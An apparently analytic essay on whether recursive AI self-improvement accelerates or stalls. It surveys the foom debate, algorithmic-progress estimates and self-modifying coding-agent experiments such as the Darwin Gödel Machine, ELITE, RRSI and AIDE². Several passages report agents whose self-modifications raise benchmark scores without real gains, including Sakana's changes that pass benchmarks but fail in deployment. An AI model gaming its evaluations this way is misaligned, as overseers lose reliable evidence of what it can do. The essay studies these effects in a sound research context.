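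In a 2008 exchange of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson uses Douglas Engelbart as a historical example. Engelbart's team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it never became radically productive and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak because the tools did not improve their users' brains, whereas an AI could improve the system that does the thinking.

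Yudkowsky and Hanson both attribute human uniqueness to modest changes in the brain, but they disagree about what those changes did. Yudkowsky thinks these changes to one design produced an enormous gain in ability. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson describes several modest changes whose main effect, he thinks, was to let people share innovations, so that human success comes from the accumulated work of many people.

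In terms of the NK model, Hanson's view is closer to a landscape where parts interact weakly. Such a landscape has few traps, but a system has to improve thousands of parts separately to climb far. His argument is therefore more about how fast self-improvement can go and whether one project can outpace the rest of the world than about whether improvement can continue. Yudkowsky expects some changes to improve performance on many tasks at once, which would allow a much faster climb.

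Hanson told Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, that an important insight in one area would not immediately give an AI an advantage in many others. Large language models are evidence against this, because one training method has improved performance in translation, programming, mathematics and much else. Hanson partly acknowledged this in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Update* (2022). He wrote that recent systems suggested architecture had a substantial influence, though not clearly more than in earlier AI, and that the best systems were only slightly ahead of their closest rivals. A broad advance can also contain many small ones, and measurements of past algorithmic progress are a better guide to the mix of large and small advances than either man's examples.

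### The space of whole AI systems

Nobody has mapped the improvement landscape of whole AI systems. Each design includes an architecture, training data, a training method, a harness and the chips that run it. The experiments on short programs could test thousands of designs because each test took little compute, but a full test of a new training method may require training a large model. Companies therefore try ideas on small models first, and what works on those may not work on large ones, as in Anthropic's experiment with research agents.

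The landscape also changes as a system improves. Hanson believes that most good ideas in software must wait for hardware cheap enough to support them, so a design that is worse than its neighbours today may be better in a few years. A system that has run out of useful changes to its harness may still be able to improve its weights. A more capable successor may also be able to make coordinated changes that its predecessor could not, as in the NK model when a step can alter two parts instead of one. A local optimum for one generation therefore need not be one for the next. But a generation that is stuck needs outside help, such as new chips or human researchers, to produce that successor.

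## Has AI progress come in small steps or large jumps?

Hanson expected progress to come from thousands of small insights, while Yudkowsky expected a few changes to matter far more than the rest. The history of language models offers a partial test, because researchers have tried to measure how much algorithms improved and which inventions contributed most.

### Measuring better algorithms

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually compare models from different years, estimate how much of the improvement came from using more compute, and credit the rest to algorithms. Economists estimate technological progress in much the same way, as the growth in output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. In both cases, any error in the other measurements becomes an error in the estimate of progress.

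In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues applied the method to more than 200 evaluations of language models. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight to nine months between 2012 and 2023, an efficiency gain of 2.5- to 2.8-fold a year, which other researchers usually round to three. Even so, they attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to greater compute and the rest to algorithms.

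These figures cover pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues also list two estimates for the whole stack, which includes later stages of training. Whitfill and colleagues put the efficiency gain at 3.5-fold a year in 2025, and Ho put it at 10-fold a year in 2026. Over three years, the first rate would multiply efficiency by about 43 and the second by 1,000.

The wider scope explains some of the difference from the pretraining figure. For example, Ho and a co-author estimated that teaching models to reason at length before answering was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it also made the models more expensive to run. But scope cannot explain why two estimates for the whole stack differ so much. Estimates of the compute behind models released since 2024 are uncertain, and any error in them causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

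### Two inventions and many refinements

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) added up the gains from individual inventions to try to explain the total gain of about 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They trained small language models, each with one modern component replaced by an older one, and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same error. Most components gave less than a twofold gain.

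The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains came to a 21.7-fold improvement over the models of the early 2010s, but making all the changes at once gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only part of their network for each token raised the total to about 76-fold, which was still 290 times too small.

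Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by testing whether inventions improve efficiency more at larger scales. The leading language models before 2017 were LSTMs, networks that process text one token at a time and keep a running summary of it. Transformers, which replaced them, can use information directly from any earlier token. In networks of up to 29 million weights, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the trend continued, the advantage was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and far larger by 2023. Later refinements to the transformer improved efficiency by about the same factor at every size tested.

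The other invention that gained value with scale was a better way to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, a recipe now named after their model Chinchilla. The two recipes give similar results at the small scales that Kaplan's group tested, but Chinchilla's advantage grows at larger scales.

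| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute levels | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. The total reconstructed gain is equivalent to about 2.1-fold a year, and is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better data, inventions they left out, or errors in their extrapolation could explain the difference.

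The extrapolation is the weakest part of this account. The 352-fold figure extends a trend from very small networks to training runs of 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, so a slight error in the slope would change the figure greatly. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers but very little time on large LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's recipe before switching to Chinchilla's.

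If the account is roughly right, Yudkowsky was right that one change to an architecture can matter more than dozens of refinements, but the benefit of switching from LSTMs to transformers arrived gradually as compute grew. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. A company that scaled up at that rate without changing its transformer design would see its advantage over an LSTM grow by about 63 per cent a year. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same company would have made no algorithmic progress. One large jump followed by steady growth in compute can therefore produce a smooth curve of algorithmic progress.

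This dependence on scale also makes good designs harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress may have made training only about 20 times more efficient for someone using 10¹⁶ operations, which is less than the 32-fold hardware gain expected from Moore's law. A design could even do worse than its rivals on small models and better on large ones, and a company that tests ideas only on small models would reject it. A design that looks like a local optimum in small-scale tests may therefore still have nearby improvements that only show up at larger scale.

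### When better algorithms have to wait for compute

Forecasts of self-improvement often assume that algorithms and compute contribute equally to capability, so that *C* = *A* · *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Under this formula, doubling *A* is always as useful as doubling *T*. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme case in which algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them:

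*C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*

Here min(*A*, *T*) means the smaller of the two numbers. The units in this example are arbitrary:

| Training compute *T* | Algorithms *A* | Capability if *C* = *A* · *T* | Capability if *C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the third row, algorithms are ten times better but capability is unchanged. The improvement has its full effect only in the last row, once compute has caught up. An AI system that discovered much better algorithms on a fixed set of chips would therefore stop gaining capability at *T*².

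Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that this limit is fundamental. Researchers may have found algorithms that favour large scales because they expected to have ever more compute, and so had little reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs. A system confined to a fixed number of chips would have a strong reason to look for such methods.

Some evidence suggests that progress towards a fixed target can be fast. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 700-fold by 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. If capability could never exceed *T*², the compute needed to match GPT-2 could not fall below a certain minimum, and seven years of improvement have evidently not reached that minimum. This doesn't show that a system could keep raising its capability with fixed compute,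 because reproducing an old result with less compute is easier than reaching a new one.

### Ceilings beneath a smooth curve

An overall growth rate can also hide the fact that some parts of a system have nearly stopped improving. Suppose that training consists of two necessary processes whose compute costs add together. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are their efficiencies, the overall efficiency *A* is given by

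1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

Suppose training consists of two processes that take 50 hours each, and AI is good at improving only the second. Making the second process ten times as fast reduces the total from 100 hours to 55, which makes training 1.8 times as fast. Another tenfold improvement reduces the total to 50.5 hours, which speeds up training by only another 9 per cent. Training can never become more than twice as fast unless the first process also improves.

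Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates while AI works on the parts it can improve, then stalls when the other parts account for nearly all the remaining work. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a model run faster, and less in designing new architectures. If so, Anthropic's 52-fold speedup of a small training program is weak evidence of how much faster AI research as a whole can become.

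A part can also have little room for improvement. A kernel is a low-level program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. If a kernel already runs at 50 per cent of the chip's maximum speed, further tuning can at most double its speed. A larger speedup requires doing the same job with less arithmetic.

### Matrix multiplication, a jump and a floor

Training and running neural networks consist largely of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns in the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen divided each matrix into four blocks and found a way to multiply the matrices with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Applying the same method repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks reduces the number of operations to about *n*^2.81.

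Mathematicians then tried to find the lowest possible exponent. By 1990 they had reached about 2.376, and the next 36 years of refinement lowered it only to about 2.371. As Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI's AI-generated proofs then lowered it to 2.258 in late September 2026 and to 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October.

The new method starts from a different problem, multiplying polynomials, which are expressions such as 2 + 3*z* + *z*². *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit version. To multiply one polynomial *A* by many others, *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on, Pass multiplies *A* by the differences *P*₁ − *zP*₂, *P*₂ − *zP*₃, and so on up to the *c*-th difference. Multiplying these results by suitable powers of *z* and adding them cancels everything except the first and last products, which have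 a gap between them. Part of one more product fits into the gap, so *c* multiplications give *c* + 1 full products and a useful part of another.

The differences are slightly longer than the original polynomials, which uses up some of the saving. Pass therefore repeats the trick across many variables to enlarge the gain, and then converts the result into a method for matrices. For a given *c*, this achieves any exponent above

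(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*)

With *c* = 2 the formula gives 3, which is no better than the ordinary method. With *c* = 10 it gives 2.367, which is lower than the result of those decades of refinement. As *c* grows, the two logarithms approach 3/*c* and 2/*c*, so the formula approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no method of multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4, and formalised that result in the proof checker Lean. The accompanying paper also shows that, for any *n*, multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. The proof shows that a better method could be used to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly, until it was smaller than a separate theorem allows.

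Before September, the exponent had stayed near 2.37, which was close to the limit of one family of methods. A new starting point then allowed a much larger improvement within days. Many researchers had expected the exponent to fall all the way to 2, but the November lower bound rules that out. A long plateau is therefore weak evidence about how much improvement remains, and so is the hope that improvement will continue to a natural-looking limit such as 2.

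### Why the jump does not speed up training

The exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become extremely large, but leaves out any constant multiplier. A method that took a million times *n*^2.25 operations would beat the ordinary *n*³ method only on matrices with more than 100 million rows, and the matrices in language models typically have thousands or tens of thousands. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous. Many earlier record-setting methods had the same problem, and *Towards Faster Feasible Matrix Multiplication by Trilinear Aggregation* (2025) describes them as usable only for matrices with more than 10¹⁰⁰ rows.

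Even Strassen's simple method has been hard to use in practice. It needs fewer operations than the ordinary method once *n* reaches 16, but *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) lists earlier versions for ordinary processors and graphics chips that became faster only once *n* reached a threshold, which ranged from about 900 to 20,000 across versions. The method creates extra matrices along the way, and moving them in and out of memory can take more time than the method saves by doing fewer multiplications.

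*FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reduced this traffic by merging steps that earlier programs had carried out separately. It also chooses between Strassen's method, related methods and the ordinary method according to the shape of the matrices and the type of chip. On matrices from language models, it outperformed standard software by 7.6 to 17.9 per cent. Most of these results exceeded the chip's nominal maximum speed, which assumes the ordinary number of multiplications. A better algorithm can therefore raise a kernel's maximum speed, but this modest increase took more than half a century to achieve.

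### Is most algorithmic progress better data?

The inventions discussed so far change how a model learns or how a chip does arithmetic. Beren Millidge proposed in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", a line Cunningham and colleagues quote. On this view, models have improved mainly because developers filter out poor text and create better examples for later training. If researchers attribute every gain not due to compute to algorithms, they will count better data as a better algorithm.

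The available figures for 2012 to 2023 do not support the claim. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older collections of web text differed in training efficiency by no more than a factor of three, while the best new collection gave a tenfold gain. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold gain is only 23 per cent of the 22,000-fold total. However, the transformer accounts for most of that total, and about 62-fold remains without it. If better data explains the whole 6.5-fold gap in their account, it makes up nearly half of that remainder on the same scale.

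These calculations are rough because Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Datasets are hard to compare, since a model's error depends on which text it has to predict. Their study also ends in 2023, and developers have since put much more effort into the data used after pretraining. Millidge's claim is therefore more plausible for recent progress than for the whole period.

If Millidge is right about recent progress, how long it can continue depends on which kind of data is being improved. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text probably brings a one-time gain, because a developer can remove the same bad pages only once. Data for later training has more room to grow, because developers can keep creating new tasks for reinforcement learning. AI systems could help design these tasks, although each one still needs a grader that rewards the right behaviour.

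## Do systems that modify themselves keep improving or stall?

People made most of the algorithmic progress measured so far, so that record cannot show whether a system could keep improving its own design. Experiments test this by letting a system change itself many times in a row. Besides raising the system's score, the changes should improve its performance on tasks not used to choose them and make it better at making further improvements. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) defines the last requirement precisely. Each successor must be able to make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and such gains must continue from one successor to the next.

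### Eurisko and STOP

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, from around 1980, used rules of thumb to make discoveries. It stored the rules in the same form as its other concepts, so they could revise one another. In 1981 it designed the fleet that won a national tournament of a space-battle game, although Lenat helped by weeding out its poor ideas. Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained why Eurisko's predecessor, AM, had done well at first and then declined. Small changes to short programs in AM's language often happened to produce meaningful mathematics, but as the programs grew longer, fewer changes did.

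In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues tried a similar idea with language models, in a system called STOP (Self-Taught Optimizer). It starts with an "improver", a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of another program and returns the best one. STOP then runs the improver on its own code and scores each new improver by how well it improves other programs. With GPT-4, the improvers got better on average over several rounds, and some used search methods that the original lacked. With the weaker GPT-3.5, they got worse. Whether the improvers get better or worse can therefore depend on the language model, which STOP never changed.

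### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that rewrites its own harness while the model's weights stay fixed. The run begins with one basic agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing or replacing whole files. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection rises with its test score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has, but never reaches zero.
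2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a feature that might help.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more. The most promising agents go on to a total of 200.

The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in open-source software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of them, compared with 20.0 per cent for the original. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned to view part of a file, to replace a single passage instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

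Two comparison runs each removed one part of the system. In one, the original agent wrote every change and the improved agents wrote none. Scores rose early but soon levelled off. In the other, the system had no archive and always edited its latest working version, so one bad change made later improvements harder. Both runs ended with lower scores than the full system. The archive also proved useful in the full SWE-bench run, because a system that kept only improvements would have discarded two ancestors of the best agent that scored lower than their parents.

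The comparison with the run in which the original agent wrote every change is good evidence that the improved agents were also better improvers, since nothing else differed. But the original agent was deliberately basic, and the effect may fade once an agent has good tools. A better file editor, for example, helps with any programming job, including rewriting an agent. The agents also could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *Hyperagents* (2026) adds that people had also designed the step that produces instructions for each change, and presents a version in which the system can edit that step too.

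Many of the gains carried over when the model or benchmark changed. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was weaker, raising the score from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent.

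### Scoring a design by its descendants

An agent that solves many tasks may still be a poor starting point for further changes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system pools the clade's test results into a measure called clade metaproductivity.

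Suppose agent A solves 10 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 15 of 60. The success rate of its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants together, is 25 out of 80, or 31 per cent. Agent B solves 8 of 20 tasks, but its descendants solve 36 of 60, so its clade's rate is 55 per cent. A system that chose agents by their own scores alone would build on A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually build on B.

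Success rates based on few tests are unreliable, so the system uses Thompson sampling. For each clade, it calculates how plausible every possible success rate is, given the successes and failures so far. It then draws one rate at random for each clade, favoring more plausible rates, and builds on the clade with the highest draw. A clade with 2 successes in 4 tests has a wide range of plausible rates and will sometimes draw a high one, so the system keeps giving it chances, whereas a clade with 50 in 100 will nearly always draw a rate close to one half.

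Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could imitate Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine. Both designs evaluate a change by everything it leads to later. In practice, the system can only estimate the measure from the descendants it has already produced, so *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the method as an approximation to the ideal.

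### Improvement without a score

In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) reran both machines alongside their own system, ELITE, which never tests its agents on tasks while they evolve. In each generation, ELITE makes seven separate improved versions of the current agent's code. A model then reads all the versions that run properly, works out which of their features are compatible, and writes one new agent that combines them. The new agent replaces its parent if it passes fixed checks, such as whether it compiles and can still call its tools.

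The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over three runs. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines used results on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to decide which agents to develop. None of the systems used the other two benchmarks while evolving.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
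| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

Scoring agents by their descendants changed the final result by only 1.6 points, or about one of the 60 tasks. More importantly, the two machines that selected agents by score gained more than 26 points on the tasks used to guide them and almost nothing on other benchmarks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had reported much better transfer, perhaps because their older language models started from much lower scores and had more room to improve. The pattern was also weaker with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, where both machines gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

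ELITE's success relied on outside feedback. When Ren and colleagues removed the fixed checks, the final agent scored 59.4 per cent on SWE-bench Pro and 45.3 per cent on Polyglot, below the starting agent on both. The language model had also learned a great deal beforehand about what makes a good coding agent.

In one run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, most of the gain came from the first accepted update, which raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 60.0 to 81.7 per cent. The next four updates together added 5 points, or three tasks. Six of the seven separate improvements in the first generation scored between 76.7 and 83.3 per cent on their own. Since nearly any sensible change helped that much, the original agent must have had some easily fixed weakness, so the later generations are a better guide to sustained improvement.

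Ren and colleagues also applied ELITE to a stronger starting point, the established coding agent mini-swe-agent, using Claude Opus 5.5. Its score on one benchmark rose from 71.7 to 73.3 per cent after the first accepted update, 80.0 after the third and 83.3 after the sixth. Its scores on the two other benchmarks rose by 8 and 6 points. Ren and colleagues did not test a variant in which the original agent wrote every change, so it is unknown whether the improved agents were better at making improvements.

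### Gains that do not carry over

A system that tests itself on the same tasks in every round gradually adapts to those tasks. Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, reports seeing self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how large this effect can be. They had Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly edit a harness and scored each version on 120 legal tasks. They then tested the final version on 40 new legal tasks and three benchmarks of other professional work.

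| Harness | Legal tasks used for selection | New legal tasks | Other professional work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| After unrestricted editing | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| After editing with RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Unrestricted editing raised the harness's score on unseen legal tasks by 2 points, so the edits captured something about legal work beyond memorised answers. Hardly any of this improvement carried over to other work, and two of the four earlier methods that Xia and colleagues tested left the harness worse at other work than it was at the start.

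RRSI stands for "regularized recursive self-improvement". In statistics, regularisation means restricting a model so that it fits the general pattern in its data and not the random variation. RRSI limits how many separate edits a proposal may contain, which makes it easier to tell which edit caused a gain, and it lowers the limit as the run goes on. It also records failed ideas so that the model doesn't keep trying them. A critic rejects edits that mention particular tasks or answers, and the system marks components for deletion if they stop producing gains.

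Another rule allows for chance variation in scores. Xia and colleagues ran the original harness several times to see how much its score varied, and called this margin δ. A new harness must score at least *S*\* − δ, where *S*\* is the best score so far. The system compares each new harness with the best score, not the latest, because otherwise small losses that could each pass for noise might add up to a large decline.

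These restrictions lowered the score by 2.3 points on the tasks used for selection and raised it by 3.3 points on other tasks. In a separate run on programming tasks, RRSI raised the score by 6.0 points on the benchmark that guided it and by 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. Xia and colleagues did not test whether the improved harness was better at improving harnesses, since a separate model proposed the edits throughout.

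### Does an improved agent improve faster?

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that the company Weco AI built to improve an agent that does AI research. In the inner loop, the research agent receives a program and a fixed budget in dollars, edits the program repeatedly to raise a score, and submits one version. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if it achieves a new best result on scores that the research agent cannot see.

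The outer loop ran by itself for eight days, tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The successes came at attempts 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so they became rarer after a quick start but did not stop. Two other runs kept fewer rewrites, two in one and four in the other.

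The original research agent always built on its best program so far and sent the model the full history of its attempts. The final agent switches among five strategies and sends short summaries, which leaves more of the budget for further attempts. It also contains a rule meant to avoid choosing programs that scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on later runs, it had never changed a choice. Selection by score can thus leave useless parts in place, and each one makes the agent harder to understand.

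The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks that were not used in the run. One of these, weather forecasting, resembled none of the original tasks. But the version from attempt 47 did better than the final version on two of the four, so the last two rewrites did not improve performance on every benchmark.

In this run, the human-built agent did all the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues then ran an "ignition test", in which the version from attempt 47 did the rewriting instead. Over three runs of 50 attempts, the score reached 0.780 on average, compared with 0.782 with the human-built agent. The improved agent came close to its final score after about 20 attempts and the human-built one after about 40, but the runs varied too much to support a conclusion. The test didn't include the original research agent, so it can't show whether the rewrites had made the agent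 better at rewriting.

The comparison run for the Darwin Gödel Machine is still the most favourable evidence that a system's improvements to itself help it make further ones. However, models that had edited their own weights became no better at editing them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that some systems have improved how they produce updates in limited settings, but that no study has established that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

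### Changing how a model learns

All these systems changed a harness. A better training algorithm could matter more, because every model trained with it would benefit, including the one that powers the next agent. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can design such an algorithm. The benchmark measures single attempts, so it can't show what happens over many rounds, but it shows how often agents can make the kind of change that later generations would inherit.

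In one study, AI agents were given a research project's code and four hours to improve its training algorithm. The researchers then ran the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result on a test that the agent could not use. A score of 0.1 means that the new algorithm does as well as the original, and 1.0 is the maximum. The average score across ten projects and 29 configurations of six AI systems was 0.166. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent made the algorithm worse or produced nothing usable.

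These scores make the agents look weaker than they are, because the top score is often unattainable. On one task, a score of 1.0 would require a model that predicts every word of ordinary text with certainty. Of the 263 agent submissions that Chi and colleagues could classify, 141 changed only the settings of the training run, such as its length or learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example by changing the error it tries to reduce. This second group scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the first group.

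Stronger systems more often changed how the model learns, which explains some of the gap. The setting that controls how long an agent reasons also had a large effect. Between the lowest and highest settings, the share of submissions that made such changes rose from 8 to 64 per cent, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. So agents often failed to try the more valuable kind of change, and more reasoning partly corrected this.

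### Three ways to stall

A system that judges its own work without outside feedback can wrongly rate a change as an improvement. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine language models revised drafts of literary translations. Revision improved fluency much more than accuracy and moved each translation towards the reviser's usual style. Self-correction works better when a model checks its answer against explicit requirements.

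A system can lose diversity even when its feedback is accurate. Reinforcement learning strengthens methods that succeed often more than methods that succeed rarely, so rare methods can disappear even if they are the only ones that work on harder problems. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when they had hundreds of attempts. The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine and the five strategies in the improved AIDE² agent work against this narrowing.

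Model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose variety, can begin with chance omissions. Suppose one in every thousand phrases in the original data is a particular phrase, and each generation trains on a sample of 1,000 phrases. The chance that the first sample omits that phrase is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A model that has never seen the phrase will not produce it, so later generations cannot recover it. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this loss of variety in several kinds of model. By the ninth generation, a language model given a passage about medieval architecture continued it by listing jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

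These experiments discarded most or all of the original data after the first generation. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers would more plausibly add generated data to what they already have. In a simple statistical model, they found that the extra error after *n* generations is proportional to *n* if each new dataset replaces the last. If the data accumulate, it is proportional to

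1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

This sum never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations there are. Keeping the real data prevents collapse but does not by itself make each generation better than the last.

Checking the generated data adds information that the model lacked about which of its attempts were correct. For example, a model can write many solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program can keep only those with the right answer for further training. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that even an imperfect checker can prevent collapse. The model still learns nothing from problems that it never solves, so someone has to keep supplying problems that it solves only some of the time.

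### Schaul's three conditions

In 2024 Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind argued that a system learning with no outside input can master any desired ability if three conditions hold: its feedback is informative and matches what people want, its experience covers a broad enough range of situations, and it has enough capacity and computing resources.

Schaul expected resources to grow over time, so he focused on feedback and coverage. Both are difficult in a closed system, which has to generate its own experience and evaluate its own results. Its data may narrow, as in model collapse, and its standard of success may drift from what people intended. He proposed having language models play many different "language games", each with its own rules and scoring method, so that no single score has to measure everything.

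Schaul's conditions fit the experiments well. The harness that Xia and colleagues edited without restrictions had accurate feedback only on legal tasks, and it improved mainly at those. But Schaul's argument doesn't specify how much feedback or coverage is enough, so it can't be used to predict how far a particular system will improve. Real systems are also rarely closed, because the people who run them can add new data, tasks and tests whenever progress slows.

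### Research questions without a score

Much of AI research has no automatic score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on this kind of work with what they call shadow evaluations. An agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's human authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The two questions were about the personas that language models adopt and about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, along with $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments.

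Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering almost without help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults in their rented computers. Their early ideas resembled those of the human authors, but they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up after weak results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction, although they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

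Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at open-ended research. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same problems appeared, so the problems were probably not specific to one model or its software. However, both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer ones may do better.

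The agents asked AI reviewers for comments on their drafts, and these reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the research. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. If such reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as the missing score for training agents. Two bad papers can't show whether the reviewers are that reliable, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

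## When is a self-modification worth its cost?

Self-improvement is worth continuing only while the gains from successful changes outweigh the resources used on all attempts. A rising score doesn't measure those resources. When AIDE² rewrote a research agent, it kept seven of its 99 rewrites, but it also had to write and test the other 92.

### The break-even point

The earlier calculation used one number for the cost of an attempt and another for the worth of an improvement, but each depends on several things. Let *g* now be the cost of generating a candidate change and *v* the cost of verifying it, while *p* is still the share of candidates that are real improvements. A better design saves an amount *s* on each later task, and the system performs *H* more tasks before the change stops being useful, perhaps because a new model has replaced the old one. If the test never makes a mistake,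 candidates pay for themselves on average when

*pHs* > *g* + *v*

Suppose that a candidate modification takes 2 million tokens to generate and 8 million to verify, that one candidate in ten is an improvement, and that an improvement saves 20,000 tokens per task. The search then saves more tokens than it uses only if the system has more than 5,000 tasks ahead of it. A better self-model raises the share of candidates that are improvements. If that share rises to four in ten, the threshold falls to 1,250 tasks.

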